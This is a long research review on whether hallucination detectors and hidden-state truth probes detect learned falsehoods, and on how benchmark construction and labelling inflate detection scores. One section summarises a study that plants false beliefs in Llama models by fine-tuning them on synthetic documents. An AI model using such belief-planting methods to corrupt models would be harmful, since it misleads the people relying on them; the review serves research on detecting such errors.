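Withholding, routing and correcting all assume that a detector's score rises because a statement is false. Sceptics' strongest argument against this assumption is that training rewards a model for predicting text, and a falsehood that appears often in that text is as predictable as a truth. If a model has learned the wrong birthplace for a politician from many web pages, it should retrieve that birthplace by the same steps as a correct one and give it the same high probability. A probe would then find no sign of uncertainty or unfamiliarity, so it would miss the error.

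Some supporters of detection concede part of this case. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) aim only to detect arbitrary errors, such as when a model asked which mutation the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes answers correctly and sometimes names the wrong one. They treat errors learned from false data as a separate problem.

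### Four things a probe might be reading

The sceptics' claim is testable because each possible signal predicts different mistakes.

| What the probe reads | A guess about an obscure person | A common myth | An obscure truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the answer | Flags it if the guesses vary | Passes it | Passes it if the model recalls it firmly |
| Familiarity with the subject | Flags it | Passes it | Wrongly flags it |
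| Wording | Flags it if it resembles the false training examples | Same | Same |
| Truth | Flags it | Flags it | Passes it |

Guesses can't settle the dispute, because a probe for uncertainty, familiarity or truth would usually flag them.

The last row needs a qualification. A probe can at best detect what the model has learned, not what is true in the world. Most large models were trained on text claiming that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and on text calling this a myth, so a probe might pick up the correction. Similar corrections could explain why Azaria and Mitchell's probe gave "The Earth is flat" a low chance of being true. If a model's training data contains only the myth, even a perfect probe of its beliefs will label the myth true.

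Familiarity is a plausible rival explanation because models have internal features that respond to whether they recognise a name. A detector can also use clues in the question itself to predict whether the model's answer will be false. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that such shortcuts inflate some published detection scores, including Azaria and Mitchell's. It also criticises tests that label a question "unanswerable" for every model, since those labels can't measure whether a particular model recognises the limits of its own knowledge.

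### Errors that come from recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence for the sceptics in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 12,293 unfinished sentences and had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete them. They hypothesised that wrong answers arise in two ways. A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because its training text strongly links him to that city. But if it has learned nothing about a person, it might name a city with no particular link to them.

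To separate these cases, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its prediction changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original probabilities P and the new ones Q:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

If blocking the name "Barack Obama" cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 0.8 to 0.2, the divergence is 0.19, with all other answers treated as one alternative. A drop from 0.30 to 0.25 would give a divergence of about 0.002. Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence for correct answers as their threshold, and called wrong answers above it "associated" hallucinations and the rest "unassociated". Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

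They then tested how well different detectors separated each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC.

| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
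| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every detector works well on unassociated errors, even the one based on page views, which contain no information about the answer. The probes' high scores on these errors could therefore come largely from familiarity. On associated errors, the detectors based on probability and page views perform close to chance, and the best probe reaches only 0.69. The hidden states seem to hold some information beyond the strength of recall, but not enough for a reliable detector.

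The mix of errors also depends on how often the subject is viewed. Among the least viewed subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most viewed, the shares were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up about 29% of all errors. A detector tested mostly on obscure subjects will therefore look better than it would be on the subjects people ask about most.

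Training a model to refuse had the same problem. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised refusals to only 33% on new questions that had produced associated errors.

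This evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers sorted errors by how strongly the subject's name influenced the answer, so some of the internal differences they found follow from the sorting. Their last-token probe read only the final layer, which isn't always the best layer to read. Most importantly, the sorting doesn't show whether the model had also learned the right answer. Associated errors may include both learned falsehoods and cases where a strong association overrode a correct fact the model had stored. A probe is more likely to catch the second kind.

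### False beliefs planted on purpose

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested learned falsehoods more directly by controlling what the model learned. They had a language model write documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated a false claim as true. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible false news, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, to obvious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

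The researchers trained a standard truth probe on general knowledge questions and applied it to the planted claims. For most claims, the probe classified the planted falsehood as true and the fact it had replaced as false. The main exceptions were the most obviously false claims. This is what the sceptics would predict, since the probe appeared to follow what the model had learned, even when that was false.

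A stricter test gave more mixed results. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, trained probes specifically to tell true facts from false ones, including the planted ones, and tested each probe on a fact it had not been trained on. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Linear probes may therefore detect false beliefs that conflict with other things the model has learned but miss isolated, plausible ones.

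Even the successes may overstate how well a probe could detect a natural misconception. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes relied on this difference.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Besides repeating falsehoods it has learned, a model can confidently give wrong answers to questions that it is able to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors. They kept the questions that a model got right in all six attempts, asked each one again with a different introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and selected the wrong answers. They then measured the model's certainty using token probability, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy.

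The threshold for certainty was the one that minimised the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. Suppose three wrong answers have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and three right ones have 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.45, only the wrong answer at 0.9 is on the wrong side, so one of the three errors counts as certain. In the experiments, between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold.

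In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated this with more natural prompts and found that 9% to 43% of such errors were made with certainty. Even an instruction to be accurate could cause an error. One such instruction led Llama 3.1 8B to change its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

These percentages can make the problem seem larger than it is. Across the prompt styles in *HACK*, models gave wrong answers to only 4% to 14% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, so certain errors affected at most about 6% of those questions. An answer also only had to be above the threshold to count as "certain", and in one of the Mistral experiments that threshold was a probability of 0.5.

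The results show that uncertainty and falsehood don't always occur together, but they don't show that a probe will miss learned falsehoods. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* deliberately excludes cases in which the model has learned the wrong answer. The later experiments in *HACK* even favour probes, which did only slightly worse on errors made with certainty than on errors in general, while certainty-based methods did much worse. The model evidently still held some of the right answers to questions it had previously answered correctly, because steering corrected 13% to 21% of its errors on them, compared with 5% to 7% on questions it had always got wrong.

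In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning, whether or not the model knew the right answer. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, about as good as guessing or worse. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 for errors that varied between samples. The probes therefore picked up some evidence of error that repeated sampling missed, but they did worse on self-consistent errors, which matter most.

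This problem may matter more as models improve. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A larger share of their errors were therefore ones that comparing samples can't detect.

### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

A probe with two labels also has no natural way to represent a lack of knowledge. If it gives a statement a 0.2 probability of being true, it must give it a 0.8 probability of being false, even if the model has learned nothing about the subject. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose a third category for statements that the model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts strongly enough to label true or false.

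They built sets of true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They then tested three existing types of true-or-false probe on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. To let these probes abstain, they added conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels designed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. They accepted a label if it was the only one in the set. If the set contained both "true" and "false" or was empty, they counted the statement as "neither".

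The two-label probes still often labelled invented statements as true or false with confidence. No stored fact about the invented Staakess could justify that confidence, so the probes must have been responding partly to something else. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that these probes partly reflect truth but also pick up accidental correlations. A high score from a two-label probe therefore doesn't show that the model has any relevant knowledge.

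Their own method, sAwMIL, examines every token and trains separate classifiers for "true", "false" and "neither". It did better than the two-label probes, including on subjects it was not trained on. The directions it found for truth and falsehood were far from exact opposites, with an effective rank of 1.93, where 1 would mean that they lay on a single line and 2 is the maximum for two directions. This supports a more limited case for probes, that hidden states contain information about truth which a simple true-or-false probe captures poorly.

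Invented names are unfamiliar as well as meaningless, so the "neither" classifier might be detecting unfamiliarity. A follow-up, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), separates the two by adding statements from fiction, which a model may have seen many times although they aren't true of the real world.

### Whether hidden states add to observable confidence

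The best way to answer the claim that probes only measure uncertainty is to compare answers that look equally certain. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) did this for questions about company accounts. Each question came with an excerpt from a financial filing, and the model had to find the relevant numbers and calculate a result, such as a growth rate. After the model's main answer, Wang sampled eight more and called the main answer confident if all eight agreed with it. On FinQA, the larger of two datasets with about 6,100 questions, 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

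The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state two thirds of the way through the model, averaged across the answer. Wang compared it with token probabilities, the model's own true-or-false judgement of its answer, and a trained classifier that combined the two. This table gives the AUROC among confident FinQA answers.

| Model | Best single output signal | Combined output signals | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
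|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probe beats the combined output signals by 0.11 to 0.16, and the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero for all three models. Hidden states therefore contain information that observable confidence does not, at least on this task. On the smaller dataset, TAT-QA, each model had only 44 to 74 confident errors, too few to establish an advantage.

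If a person can review 20% of Qwen3 8B's answers, choosing them by the probe's score catches 45% of all errors and 40% of confident errors. Choosing them by the model's own judgement catches 37% and 23%.

However, two comparisons in the same study weaken the evidence that the probe detects falsehood. A probe on a copy of Qwen3 8B with random weights still scored about 0.63 on a pilot set by using surface features of the text, so 0.63 is a fairer baseline than 0.5. The probe that read the hidden state before the answer also achieved most of the advantage, although it could only predict which questions the model was likely to get wrong. Reading the answer added about 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma and almost nothing for Llama. Much of the signal may therefore come from the difficulty of the question, which the model's outward confidence doesn't reflect.

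Between 38% and 53% of the confident errors were computation errors, in which the model found the right numbers but calculated the wrong result. The probe detected these with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for the combined output signals. In another 27% to 38%, the model's reasoning left out at least one of the numbers it needed. The filing supplied the facts in both cases, so these errors provide little evidence about falsehoods that a model has learned. Wang's results therefore contradict the claim that probes add nothing to observable confidence, but they mostly don't address the sceptics' argument about false beliefs.

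### Which errors need outside evidence

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sort a model's errors by whether it can reach the right answer. They repeat the question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. If any version produces the right answer, the model has accessible knowledge. If every version produces a wrong answer without expressing doubt, the knowledge is probably missing or out of reach. About ten paraphrases are enough for fairly stable labels. The test needs a known right answer, so it can sort errors in research but can't detect them in use.

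Kim and colleagues used this test to re-evaluate 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models. Detectors gave higher scores to responses that openly expressed doubt than to confident errors, which supports the sceptics. But for errors that no rewording corrected, internal signals were more informative than output signals.

A detector can in principle catch a guess by reading the model's uncertainty or its unfamiliarity with the subject. It can also catch some errors on questions the model is able to answer, because the hidden states may still favour the right answer or reflect a faulty calculation. It can detect a falsehood the model has learned if that falsehood conflicts with enough of the model's other knowledge.

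A model's hidden states give a detector no principled basis for rejecting a false belief that is plausible and consistent with everything else the model has learned. Suppose a model has learned two people's birth dates from equally ordinary web pages, and one page was wrong. A probe could tell the wrong date from the right one only through an accidental correlation. Checking the date requires a reliable document, a search or a person who knows. Facts that changed after training also need an outside check, as do obscure truths that a detector flags because they are unfamiliar.

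A second model can also help if it has learned different errors. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave that answer too only 9.6% of the time. But two models that have learned the same myth will agree on it. Outside evidence doesn't guarantee a correction either. Kim and colleagues found that errors no rewording could fix were also the hardest to correct with external knowledge.

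## Whether benchmark scores measure real detection

A detector can score well without recognising falsehood if the true and false answers in a test set differ in some other way. This is a particular risk with supplied answers, because the people or models that wrote the false ones may have left clues in the wording.

The table compares six common benchmarks. The first four rows follow the papers that introduced each benchmark: *TruthfulQA* (2021), *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) and *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024), which presented HaluBench. The last two rows describe how researchers usually run TriviaQA and LongFact.

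| Test set | Who wrote the answers | Who labelled them | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The benchmark's creators | The creators, with a source for each question | A false answer, often a popular misconception |
| HaluEval | An existing answer key (true) and ChatGPT on instruction (false) | Nobody; the label follows from the instruction | An answer that conflicts with the supplied facts or misses the question |
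| RAGTruth | Six models from 2023 | Two people per response | Anything the source text contradicts or doesn't support, even if true |
| HaluBench | Mostly answer keys, ChatGPT and GPT-4o | Mostly nobody; people checked a sample | An answer the source text doesn't support |
| TriviaQA | The tested model | A program or second model, using an answer key | An answer that doesn't match the key |
| LongFact | The tested model | A model with web search | A detail the search contradicts or can't confirm |

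These definitions can conflict. If a response says that a restaurant takes credit cards and the source text doesn't mention payment, RAGTruth counts an error even if the restaurant does take them. A perfect detector of factual errors would lose points for not flagging that claim.

HaluBench mainly tests whether a detector can spot an altered answer. Of its roughly 15,000 examples, only 900, or about 6%, are responses that a model wrote in the ordinary way. These came from RAGTruth, and 160 of them contain a hallucination. Ravi and colleagues took another 10,000 examples from HaluEval and 4,000 from four sets of questions about finance, medicine and general reading. For half of the 4,000, GPT-4o changed the right answer as little as possible while making it inconsistent with the source text. The labels are fairly good, agreeing with a human annotator 94% of the time in a check of 200 examples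 from those four sets.

### False answers written to order

Li and colleagues made HaluEval's false answers by giving ChatGPT a question, the right answer and some background facts, and telling it to write something plausible but wrong. In their example, "U.S. Highway 60" became "U.S. Highway 70". ChatGPT produced two candidates in different ways and then picked the more convincing one. The false answers fooled other models and ChatGPT itself, which classified only 62.6% of the question-answering examples correctly.

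They did not fool a classifier trained on such examples. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a text classifier that had no access to a language model's hidden states while it answered. They report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier's F1 was 99.6% on HaluEval but only 66% to 69% on RAGTruth and on TRIVIA+, a new set of natural model responses. Part of this gap arises because half of HaluEval's answers are false, a larger share than in the other two sets. Flagging every answer would therefore give an F1 of 67% on HaluEval but only about 45% to 52% on the others. The rest of the gap suggests that deliberately written false answers, like those in HaluEval, are much easier to recognise than natural errors.

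Length may be one clue that a HaluEval answer is false. The instruction for writing the false answers allowed ChatGPT about five more words than the right answer had, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, found that the false answers tend to be longer. Hidden states contain information about an answer's wording, so a probe can also use length and any other clues in the wording.

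HaluEval also includes 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses labelled by people, who found hallucinations in 19.5% of them. These responses are more natural, but Li and colleagues kept only the prompts for which three ChatGPT responses differed most. This favours errors that vary between samples and leaves out many that a model repeats.

### Twenty-two detectors on six test sets

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, including TruthfulQA, HaluEval, RAGTruth and HaluBench. The study used 12 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, but tested all 22 methods only on Llama 3.3 70B. It tested a handful of methods on the other 11 models, using two datasets.

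They argue that much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from the construction of the tests. Their main evidence is a baseline that reads only text. It turns each answer into a list of word counts, giving rare words more weight, and measures how similar two lists are:

score = cosine(false answer, reference answer)

This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that a probe with a similar score may only be detecting differences in wording.

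The conclusion is probably right, but the baseline is weak evidence for it because the formula uses the reference answer, which a real detector wouldn't have. If the correct answer is the reference itself, its similarity is always 1, and any differently worded answer scores lower. A near-perfect result would then show only that the false answers differ from the true ones. Chen and colleagues' classifier didn't use the reference answer, so its 99.6% is more informative.

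Hussain and Kantarcioglu also say that HaluEval puts the right and the false answer in the same prompt. The format they tested does, but in the original recognition test, Li and colleagues showed each model one of the two answers, chosen at random. Earlier studies that used one answer at a time may therefore have avoided this problem.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran a more direct test, comparing a probe's performance on HaluEval's supplied answers with its performance on the model's own answers to HaluEval questions. The probe averages a response's hidden states at each of four layers and feeds the differences between layers to a logistic regression. They call it DRIFT, but it is different from Bhatnagar and colleagues' method of the same name. Its AUROC was 0.96 on the supplied answers and 0.62 on the model's own. Elsewhere, the paper gives the same probe's HaluEval score as 0.91 or 0.64,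 so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA was among the best methods on two datasets. The version tested here was a logistic regression on one layer instead of a small neural network. With Llama 3.3 70B it scored 0.75 on TruthfulQA and 0.91 on HaluBench, and its HaluBench average across the 12 models was 0.88. Sampling ten answers and checking them for contradictions scored 0.54 on HaluBench with the same model.

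Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 HaluBench examples, half of which contain hallucinations. The whole of HaluBench has only 160 natural hallucinations, so at least 90 of their 250 must be answers that a model falsified on instruction. They are therefore wrong to treat the HaluBench score as a success on freely generated answers. Their text baseline also scored 0.77 on HaluBench, although they describe it as no better than chance on generated answers. SAPLMA scored well above that, at 0.91, which suggests that it detects something beyond simple differences in wording, but the score is weak evidence of how well it would detect a model's own errors.

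SAPLMA scored 0.54 on HaluEval but 0.91 on HaluBench, which is also odd because two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval. The two-answer prompt might explain the gap, since a probe that reads both answers at once can't easily identify which one to score.

### The mean-difference direction

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* studies supplied answers more systematically. It covers three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of true and false answers to the same prompts: TruthfulQA, the dialogue part of HaluEval, and FaithDial, another dialogue set. A logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights averaged an AUROC of 0.952, and none of the researchers' more complex designs did better.

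Much of this score comes from one direction in the hidden states. To find it, the researchers average the hidden states of the false answers, average those of the true answers, and subtract:

δ = μ(false) − μ(true)

A new answer with hidden state h scores δ·h, where δ is the average hidden state of the false answers minus that of the true ones. Suppose hidden states have two entries, the false answers average (1.0, 0.5) and the true ones average (0.2, 0.9). Then δ is (0.8, −0.4). An answer with the hidden state (1.5, 0.4) scores 1.04, and one with (0.2, 1.0) scores −0.24, so the first looks more like a false answer.

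This mean-difference direction had an AUROC of 0.834 on its own. It does worse than the full probe because it ignores how much each entry varies within the two groups. If the first entry also varies for reasons unrelated to truth, δ still gives it a large weight, while logistic regression can learn to rely on steadier entries.

When the researchers removed this direction from the hidden states, detection fell to 0.499. They take this as evidence that the signal is mostly a difference in averages, but the result is almost mathematically guaranteed for a linear probe. Once the two groups have the same average, any weighted sum of the entries also has the same average in both, so the probe has almost nothing to use.

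Neither answer length nor perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, explains the high scores. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61 on the three sets, and perplexity averaged 0.53. The supplied false answers were therefore not much longer than the true ones, or much less probable under the models.

The more serious problem is that a direction learned from supplied answers may not detect falsehoods in answers the model generates. Researchers tested this in a small pilot with Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and 817 of the model's own answers to TruthfulQA, of which 370 were false. On supplied answers, a full probe reached an AUROC of 0.943. But when the researchers took the mean-difference direction from the supplied answers and applied it to the generated ones, its AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The direction separating true from false generated answers was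 almost at right angles to the first, with a cosine of −0.095, where 1 would mean the two directions were the same.

The single direction's score of 0.477 is most fairly compared with the 0.815 it scored on supplied TruthfulQA answers with the base version of the same model. The 0.952 figure is for the full probe. The pilot covers one model and one dataset, and the researchers did not report how well a probe trained on the generated answers would do, though Orgad and colleagues found that such probes can work. The pilot does show that a high score on supplied answers is no guide to whether the same direction will detect the model's own errors.

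### Opposite results on RAGTruth

RAGTruth should be a fairer test than HaluEval because its errors occurred naturally and people labelled them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that all their methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, and call it an unsolved benchmark. But *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports scores of 0.879 to 0.894 on the same set.

Rathmayr and colleagues have a model read the source text, the question and a finished response that another model wrote. They average the reading model's hidden states over the response at one layer. Principal component analysis then reduces this average to the 512 numbers that capture most of the variation between examples. A logistic regression uses those numbers to estimate the probability that the response contains something unsupported. The table compares this method with the DRIFT probe in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's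 study.

| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training responses | about 400 | 15,090 |
| Test responses | about 100 | 2,700 |
| Reading model | Llama 3.3 70B | Four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters |
| Layers | Four, at 60% to 85% of the model's depth | One, at 50% to 58% |
| Precision of the model's weights | 4 bits | 16 bits |
| Numbers fed to the probe | 49,164 | 512 |
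| AUROC | 0.47 | 0.879 to 0.894 |

The small sample is the most likely explanation. Only about 31 of the 100 test responses would contain a hallucination, so a useless detector could easily score anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62 by chance. The probe also had more than 100 parameters per training example. Sample size can't be the only cause, because the same probe reached 0.91 on HaluBench with just as few examples. HaluBench answers are usually short, while RAGTruth responses are much longer and count as errors if they contain a single unsupported phrase. Averaging over a long response dilutes the signal from that phrase, so a probe probably needs more examples to learn the pattern.

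Rathmayr and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much the other differences matter. Without compression and with an ordinary penalty on large weights, their probes fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored only 0.786 to 0.851 on the test set. A stronger penalty reduced this overfitting as effectively as compression did. Reading the last layer instead of a middle one lowered the score by 0.05 to 0.08, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu didn't read layers that deep.

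The effect of quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, is harder to judge. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally trained a probe at one precision and used it at another, its score fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 4-bit weights for both steps, so their scores may not have dropped in this way. None of these differences alone would reduce a score of 0.88 to chance, and nobody has rerun the smaller experiment with more data to settle the matter.

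The claim that every method fails on RAGTruth also conflicts with Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results table. The table lists an AUROC of 0.78 for a probe that measures how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers, and 0.39 for another method, both outside the stated range of 0.43 to 0.57. The 0.78 could be a mistake in the table, but if it is correct, the summary is wrong. SAPLMA also scored 0.803 on RAGTruth responses from Llama models in earlier work, compared with 0.46 in their paper. The evidence clearly favors the view that probes can detect many of the errors in RAGTruth.

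Methods that measure a model's uncertainty face another problem. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe RAGTruth as a test in which the model responds freely, but the human labels are for responses written by six older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. If Llama 3.3 70B read those responses, its uncertainty would reflect its own likelihood of making a mistake rather than that of the model that wrote them, so near-chance scores would be unsurprising.

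### How much of the 0.89 is real

The higher scores on RAGTruth should also be discounted somewhat, because a detector could do fairly well just by identifying which model generated a response. The six models' hallucination rates ranged from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral 7B. A detector that scored every response by its model's average rate, ignoring the content, would have an AUROC of 0.72.

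When Rathmayr and colleagues scored each writer's responses separately, the average for their best probe fell from 0.894 to 0.857. Scoring the three types of task separately gave almost the same average, 0.859. The probe therefore keeps most of its performance, but 0.86 is a better estimate than 0.89. Leaving one of the six writers out of training changed the score on that writer's responses by about 0.02 at most.

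Response length alone had an AUROC of 0.664 on the test set, but it explains little of the probe's score. When the researchers compared only responses of similar length, the score fell by 0.013, to 0.881.

The researchers also asked each reading model directly whether any part of the response was unsupported, and used the probability of "yes" as a score. This score had an AUROC of 0.418 to 0.728. Reading the same model's hidden states instead raised the AUROC by at least 0.166 in all four cases. Obeso and colleagues found a similar gap on long answers. But the researchers here tried only one prompt, and one model scored below chance with it, so the real gap is probably smaller.

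LettuceDetect, a 396-million-parameter text classifier trained on the same human labels, scored 0.864. The best probe, on a 14-billion-parameter model, scored only 0.030 higher, so most of its performance doesn't require a large model's hidden states. The two methods make somewhat different mistakes, because averaging their outputs raised the score to 0.924.

None of the reading models wrote the responses they judged, so these results don't show that a model's hidden states reveal its own errors. The same is true of Obeso and colleagues' tests on other models' answers.

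A detector with a good AUROC can still wrongly flag many responses. On responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, only about 10% of which contained a hallucination, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.82 but an F1 of about 0.40. A detector would have that F1 if it caught 70% of the responses with hallucinations and only 28% of its flags were correct. The probe used a fixed cut-off of 0.5, and a cut-off chosen for these models might do better.

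### Wrong labels and answer length

Benchmark scores also depend on how accurate the labels are. Many studies of short answers have used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap developed for evaluating summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both the answer and the reference, then calculates F1 from the fraction of each text that the sequence covers. A common rule labels an answer as a hallucination if its F1 is below 0.3.

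If the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the shared sequence has one word, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and the F1 is 0.29. The rule labels this correct answer a hallucination. But if the reference is "10 May 1940" and the model writes "12 May 1940", two of the three words match, the F1 is 0.67, and the rule accepts the wrong date.

*The Illusion of Progress* compared labels from ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini with human judgements of 200 answers from Mistral 7B. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled as hallucinations were wrong. The figure for GPT-4o mini, which judged meaning, was 74%, so it also mislabelled some correct answers. Both methods caught 96% of the wrong answers. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L would usually do better than this.

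Several detectors scored differently when the labels came from GPT-4o mini instead of word overlap. The table gives AUROC figures for questions from Google searches, with no example answers in the prompt.

| Detector | Mistral 7B, word overlap | Mistral 7B, GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B, word overlap | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
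| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |

Eigenscore measures how much the hidden states of several sampled answers differ. Mistral's perplexity score fell by 31% relative to the original score; the paper gives 45.9% because it divides by the new score. Llama's perplexity score barely changed on the same questions, and on TriviaQA it improved from 0.733 to 0.789.

The wrong labels inflate detectors' scores because both the labels and some detectors depend on answer length. Extra words lower the overlap with a short reference, so ROUGE-L tends to label long answers as hallucinations even when they are true. Any detector that responds to length will then agree with the labels. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. When the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any information, the AUROC under ROUGE-L rose from 0.852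 to 0.964.

Labelling problems don't fully explain the link between length and errors, because wrong answers tended to be longer even with GPT-4o mini's labels. With five examples in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral across three datasets, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. For Llama, the figures were 0.721 for length and 0.773 for semantic entropy. Length is therefore a weak but real clue, and a complex detector adds little unless it clearly outperforms length.

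The study did not test trained probes, but they could be even more vulnerable. A probe trained on word-overlap labels would learn to predict overlap, and therefore length. The study also counted refusals as hallucinations, as some other studies do. In such a test, a detector gets credit for recognising the words "I don't know", even though the model has said nothing false.

Random labelling mistakes have the opposite effect and lower a good detector's score. If a random tenth of the labels in each of two equal groups are wrong, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only 0.90. Real mistakes are rarely random, because annotators and judging models tend to mislabel particular kinds of answer. Chen and colleagues found that systematic mistakes in the training labels, unlike random ones, significantly harmed detection.

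### What a trustworthy test needs

Chen and colleagues list seven properties that a good benchmark should have, and none of the 23 benchmarks they reviewed has all seven. They regard natural errors and labels checked by people as essential. The other five are long source texts, several types of hallucination, several models, several domains, and training labels with realistic mistakes.

The researchers say their own set, TRIVIA+, has all seven. Its source texts average 9,300 characters, and up to six people labelled each response. But to find more errors, the researchers kept only questions on which one model's answer had little word overlap with the reference. This filter also selects long correct answers, as the Canberra example shows, so detectors that respond to length still need checking.

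A benchmark can test whether a model's hidden states reveal its own errors only if that model wrote the answers, under prompts like those it will receive in use. RAGTruth can't meet this condition for a newer model unless people label new responses from that model. The test answers and training answers should also be labelled by different people or systems, so that a detector gets no credit for learning one grader's habits.

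A probe's score is more informative when compared with the scores of simple alternatives: answer length, a text classifier trained on the same labels, the question alone, and a probe on the same network with random weights, like the one Wang used. If the answers come from several models or tasks, researchers should also report the score for each one separately. They should choose layers, penalties and cut-offs before looking at the test set. Rathmayr and colleagues disclose that they scored about 944 configurations on their test set. They estimate that picking the best of 84 combinations of reading model and score weights inflated the combined detector's AUROC by only 0.002, but this estimate doesn't cover their other choices.

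The test must also include enough errors, which is harder with good models because they make fewer. Of GPT-4's 450 test responses in RAGTruth, only 42 contained a hallucination, and the 95% confidence interval for the combined detector ran from 0.807 to 0.930. Someone choosing a detector for a model like GPT-4 would need several hundred labelled errors, and should compare precision and recall at the error rate they expect in use.

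## Whether a detector trained in one domain works in another

Few developers have several hundred labelled errors from the material their detector will read. Most train it on material that is easy to label, usually trivia questions, and hope that it works elsewhere. The new material may cover a different subject, such as medicine, or use a different task format, such as multiple choice instead of written answers. The answers may also be longer or come from a different model, and errors may be more or less common.

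Researchers use the word "domain" for almost any of these changes, which makes their results hard to compare. For example, ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is labeled "science" in one of the studies below and "commonsense" in another.

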